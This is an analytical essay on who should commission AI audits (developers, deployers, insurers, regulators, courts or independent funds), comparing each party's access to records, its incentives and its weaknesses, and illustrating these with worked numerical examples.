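Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but whoever commissions the audit decides what the auditor examines. A developer could hire an excellent firm and ask it only about data security. Deployers, insurers, public bodies, courts and independent organisations could commission audits instead. They differ in which records they can obtain and which questions they would rather avoid.

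### The developer

A developer can give an auditor its complete logs, the exact version in use, interviews with staff and the means to run an experiment on randomly chosen users. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's case for leaving the developer in charge. The case is that the developer's internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", so the developer can bring in outsiders at the times and levels of depth most likely to produce useful results.

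The Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work, for example by rerunning tests whose results fell close to a danger threshold. They can apply their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They can also add expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. In the Forum's view, this work complements internal safety processes but doesn't replace them.

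The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, which protects trade secrets and the model itself. But the developer has to judge what that minimum is, and assessors can't ask for a record they don't know exists. NTIA also warns that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they expect outsiders to read the results.

Developers have good reason to ask whether a safeguard works, because they can often fix a fault before it causes a lawsuit. They have less reason to ask whether people who use a chatbot for hours a day would be better off using it less, because the remedy could cost them business.

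The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on developers to commission their own audits. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways.
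- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". They add that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, and that the accord leaves open making them law later.

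The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
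| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house rules for those safeguards into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract in December and receive the findings years later. The board committee may also have little to review in January, because even a limited-assurance audit takes weeks.

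The December wording is also looser. In September the auditor was to assess whether the controls work, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a commitment to hire one "to monitor model safety". A contractor could monitor safety readings without ever judging whether the controls work.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define independence. She gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, which the accord doesn't rule out. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. An auditor could meet every requirement of the accord without learning how many people use a model or how it affects them.

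### A deployer or large customer

Customers want to know whether a system works for them before they buy it or renew a contract. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that assurance helps firms to "confidently invest in new products and services".

A hospital can match a system's alerts with patient records, and it can install the software ward by ward so that wards still without it serve as a comparison group. It usually can't see inside the model or examine other customers' results. It can ask for version numbers, notice of updates and permission to test as conditions of purchase, though a small clinic has little power to insist on such terms.

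In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations that use generative AI. The providers can test a whole application where people use it, including the instructions and filters the deployer added to the model. The pilot concentrates on technical testing, so it doesn't measure how the application affects the people it serves.

Deployers also have reasons to avoid some questions. An audit might show that alerts arrived on time but staff on understaffed wards ignored them, or that an employer's hiring software rejected women more often than men. The manager who chose a system may not want to learn that it was a poor purchase.

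Cost is another obstacle, because one customer would pay for an audit that benefits every customer. Suppose an audit of sepsis software costs $1 million and is worth $20,000 to each hospital using it. No hospital would pay for it alone. If the 731 hospitals that used Epic's second model in August 2025 shared the cost, each would pay about $1,400. A hospital association or a public health service could organise this, although each hospital would still need to check its own threshold and outcomes.

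### An insurer

Insurers pay for some of the harm that a faulty system causes, so they have a financial reason to find faults. Tech Policy Press traces insurance-linked inspection to a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. The article argues that companies would have "a clear economic incentive" to commission credible audits if AI insurers offered large discounts to those that undergo them.

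Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, which makes the insurer's expected cost $100,000. An audit, with the repairs that follow, cuts the chance to 1%:

**largest affordable discount = (2% − 1%) × $5 million = $50,000**

The company and the insurer can both gain if the audit costs $30,000. But the low end of the estimate for limited assurance of a frontier developer is $300,000, and the discount would cover that cost only if the potential claim were at least $30 million.

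An insurer can require access to logs or test results as a condition of cover, and it can compare claims from many companies. But it has little reason to investigate a harm that nobody can claim for, such as a slight rise in loneliness among a chatbot's users. It may also prefer to keep its findings private, because they help it set prices and could help plaintiffs sue its customers.

AI can also cause many losses at the same time. Boilers mostly fail one by one, but if 1,000 policyholders use the same AI model, a single bad update could lead all of them to claim in the same week. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that this makes the insurance model harder to apply, and says that the insurance model needs clear liability laws to work.

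Insurers and customers both have an interest in the certification of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, sells both insurance for agents and certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Desai, it has joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to pair this certificate with the SOC 2 examinations of company controls that accountants already sell. The joint service includes quarterly technical tests of agents.

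A certificate gives a buyer more recent evidence than a one-time audit, but if a vendor updates its agent every month, two out of three versions may never be retested. The organisation selling the certificates also has mixed incentives, because it has a reason to grant them if it earns fees from them and a reason to refuse them to dangerous products if it pays claims. It has less reason to be strict if another insurer bears the losses.

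Claims data could eventually show whether certification prevents harm, but simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. An insurer could instead offer free audits to a random half of its customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of companies that make a claim each year, it would need about 2,300 companies in each half.

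### A regulator or public audit office

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in trials that follow the US drug regulator's rules. It argues that in high-stakes industries "we don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks".

A regulator with the right legal powers can demand logs from a developer and records from its customers, then combine them. It also has reason to consider people who never chose to use a system, such as rejected job applicants. Public audit offices usually have narrower powers because they examine government agencies. New York City's Comptroller could obtain police records of gunshot alerts but would have no similar authority over a private employer's hiring software.

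The UK government has chosen to improve the private market for audits and leave companies to commission them. It counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, of which independent providers were a relatively small part. The UK Government considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Professional certification or registration** would show that individual auditors have the right skills.
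- **Process certification** would give a quality mark to a method, such as a bias audit.
- **Accreditation** would show that a whole firm is competent and impartial.

The government chose to start with individual auditors because it judged the market too immature for the other options. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and list the skills auditors need. The government has also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The skills research it commissioned concluded that auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

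The consortium will also work out what information each type of audit requires, which could help companies that want an audit but fear disclosing too much. The plan gives auditors no new right of access, so they still can't get information that a client refuses to provide. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Professional standards could make that work more consistent, but the client would still decide which questions the audit covers.

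### Risks of public control

The US government's testing centre shows how political pressure can threaten a public auditor. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former officials say the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

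Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither ABC News nor Reuters reports that the White House changed any finding, but outsiders would find such a change harder to detect now that publication has ended.

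Governments can also have a stake in an audit's result. On the day Trump signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and his administration introduced America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use public services. An auditor who reports to the White House would find it awkward to criticise that chatbot. An audit office that answers to a legislature, or an elected one such as New York City's Comptroller, has more protection from the officials whose systems it examines.

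Public bodies may also lack expertise. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and companies control much of the data and computing power that auditors need. An agency can hire outside specialists, but its staff still need to know enough to write the questions and recognise a poor answer.

A regulator with access to chatbot logs could also use them for surveillance. People discuss illness, immigration status, abortion and politics with chatbots, and police or prosecutors might want those conversations. An audit law could bar officials from using the logs for anything except the audit and let the auditor take away only totals.

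Totals need protection too. Suppose an auditor can request any count that covers at least 100 users. It asks how many users in a town discussed abortion, and the answer is 112. It then asks for the same count without 43-year-old pharmacists, and the answer is 111. The town has only one 43-year-old pharmacist, so the auditor has learned that this person discussed abortion.

The company's system can prevent this by adding a random error to each answer. With a typical error of about ten, the answers might be 119 and 104, and the difference would reveal almost nothing about one person. The same error would hardly matter in a national count of 200,000. The system must also limit the number of questions, because someone who asked the same question hundreds of times could average the answers to cancel out the errors.

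### A court

Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, arguing after the accord that Americans need "robust legal liability" as well as regulation to reduce harm from AI. Liability also creates a way to obtain evidence, because a judge can order a developer and a deployer to produce records that neither would release voluntarily, such as the ChatGPT logs in the publishers' copyright case.

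A court can also arrange a continuing audit. Under Meta's settlement over discriminatory housing advertisements, an outside reviewer checked whether the company's new system for distributing advertisements met agreed limits on differences by sex and estimated race. The court had the final say in disputes over what information Meta had to disclose, so Meta couldn't narrow the review simply by withholding records.

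US federal judges can appoint their own technical experts and, in most civil cases, make the parties pay them. The parties then pay for an expert the judge selected. Judges rarely do this, and usually rely on experts hired by each side.

Courts act only after someone brings a case, and they decide whether the defendant broke the law or caused a particular injury. The evidence may show how one user was harmed without showing how often similar harm occurs. By the time of trial, nearly everyone may have access to the system, so an expert may have no comparison group for estimating its effect. If the parties settle, confidentiality terms may keep the expert's findings from the public.

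### Independent funds, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups

At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that outside evaluators can make evaluations deeper, broader and more independent.

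Outside organisations can test an AI system's behaviour without the developer's permission, as the European broadcasters did with news assistants. They can also collect donated chat histories and run some experiments, such as paying people to stop using AI. But they can't verify a developer's usage statistics without its logs.

These organisations can also choose questions that a company would avoid, but each has its own preferences. Campaign groups look for harms that support their cause, newsrooms want a striking story, and academics want a result that a journal will publish. Suppose 20 groups each test a different harmless product, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

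**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

If one of 20 tests produces an alarming result and newspapers report only that one, readers won't know that the other 19 found nothing. A funder can reduce this problem by requiring researchers to publish every audit it pays for.

An organisation that doesn't need developers' money can still depend on them for access. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research says that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood could therefore risk publishing an unwelcome finding, but its researcher was able to examine OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI invited him.

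A pooled fund would give such organisations a steadier income. Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, who would have no direct contract with the companies. The assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

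A $10 million contribution would pay for up to ten moderate-assurance audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate cost at least $1 million each. It could also support large trials, since paying $100 each to the roughly 47,000 people needed to detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 risk would cost $4.7 million.

### Which party is suited to which task

The table compares the candidates on the main tasks in an audit of use and effects. The ratings are judgements based on each candidate's access and incentives.

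| Commissioning party | Verify usage statistics | Test behaviour | Validate outcomes | Measure effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong access, but a reason to defend its own figures | Strong access, but may narrow the questions | Weak without customers' records | Strong means, weak motive |
| Deployer or large customer | Good for its own users only | Good for its own setting | Strong | Good if it plans before installation |
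| Insurer | Limited to policyholders | Good as a condition of cover | Limited mainly to claims | Weak for harms it doesn't insure |
| Regulator or public audit office | Strong if the law gives access to logs | Good with enough expertise | Strong if it can combine records | Good with powers, money and time |
| Court | Strong within one case | Possible through an appointed expert | Good for the people in the case | Usually weak |
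| Fund, university, newsroom or campaign group | Weak without logs | Strong from outside | Needs a partner with records | Good if the experiment doesn't need the developer |

The developer is often the only party that can randomly assign a new feature to millions of users, but it also has the most to lose if the experiment finds harm. A university may be eager to run the same experiment but have no way to do so. Another party could require the developer to cooperate, which would divide the job of commissioning the audit between several parties.

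### Dividing the roles

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists current proposals for dividing the work of assessing AI: audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies. It warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

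| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who sets the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit under the accord | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the accord's broad aims | The developer can choose a lenient auditor and a narrow scope |
| Market of licensed auditors | Developer | Developer, from a list | The law or the licensing body | The developer can still look for the most lenient name on the list |
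| Voluntary pooled fund | Developers together | Fund | Fund | Contributors can leave |
| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | Public body | Public body | Political pressure and weak expertise |
| Court-appointed expert | Parties to the case | Judge | Judge | It covers only one dispute |

Licensing auditors sets a minimum standard but doesn't remove a developer's incentive to shop around for a lenient one. Suppose ten auditors have licences, and eight of them would report a certain borderline fault. If a public body picks one at random, the chance that the audit reports the fault is 80%. If the developer chooses and knows which two are lenient, it can hire one of them and reduce that chance to zero without breaking any rule.

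Under the draft Great American AI Act, large developers would need an audit every six months from a state-licensed verification organisation. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such organisations, argues for this approach in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It says that they would examine the models with their own tools, and calls this "an independent crash-test of the product". These audits would go further than checking whether a developer followed its own plan, but they would still concentrate on catastrophic harm and wouldn't show how people use the models after release.

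The draft would also protect the verification organisations from some liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Without protection, a small auditor might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But protection also makes it cheaper to hide a fault. The auditor with a $500,000 contract at stake would lose less money by reporting a fault if the chance of exposure was above 10%. If protection cut the cost of exposure from $5 million to $1 million, that threshold would rise to 50%. Narrower protection could cover honest mistakes but not the concealment of findings.

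Legal protection for the companies carries a similar risk. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier proposal, which Fathom backed, to give companies some immunity from lawsuits if they proved they met safety standards. If those standards omitted a harm, the people who suffered it could lose their best way to obtain compensation and evidence. The law California eventually passed merely lets courts consider an audit.

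The source of the money matters even when no company chooses its own auditor. Suppose companies voluntarily contribute $150 million to a pooled fund, with $50 million coming from one company. If that company leaves after a critical report, the fund loses a third of its income, so the fund's managers have a reason to treat it gently. A company can't opt out of a compulsory levy, though it can lobby legislators to reduce it.

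Who pays depends on what the levy is charged on. A charge on capital spending falls on companies that build data centres and train models, but may miss those that put other companies' models into products for hospitals or teenagers. Legislators could instead charge by use. One cent a year for each weekly user would raise $10 million from a service with a billion weekly users, and very small services could be exempt. Independent auditors would then need to check the number of users, which would give them regular access to usage records.

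Under a levy, the public body that selects the auditor could still favour a firm with political connections. It could reduce this risk by choosing auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. For AI, it would first have to exclude firms that had recently worked for the developer, which might leave few to choose from.

The public body would also have to write the questions, though the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement about the main risks of AI or how they might arise. A fixed set of questions, such as what share of crisis conversations led to a referral, would let readers compare developers and follow changes over time. But developers would learn to perform well on those questions, so the body could reserve part of each audit's budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions the auditor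 chooses after seeing the records. It could also invite deployers, users and outside researchers to suggest questions.
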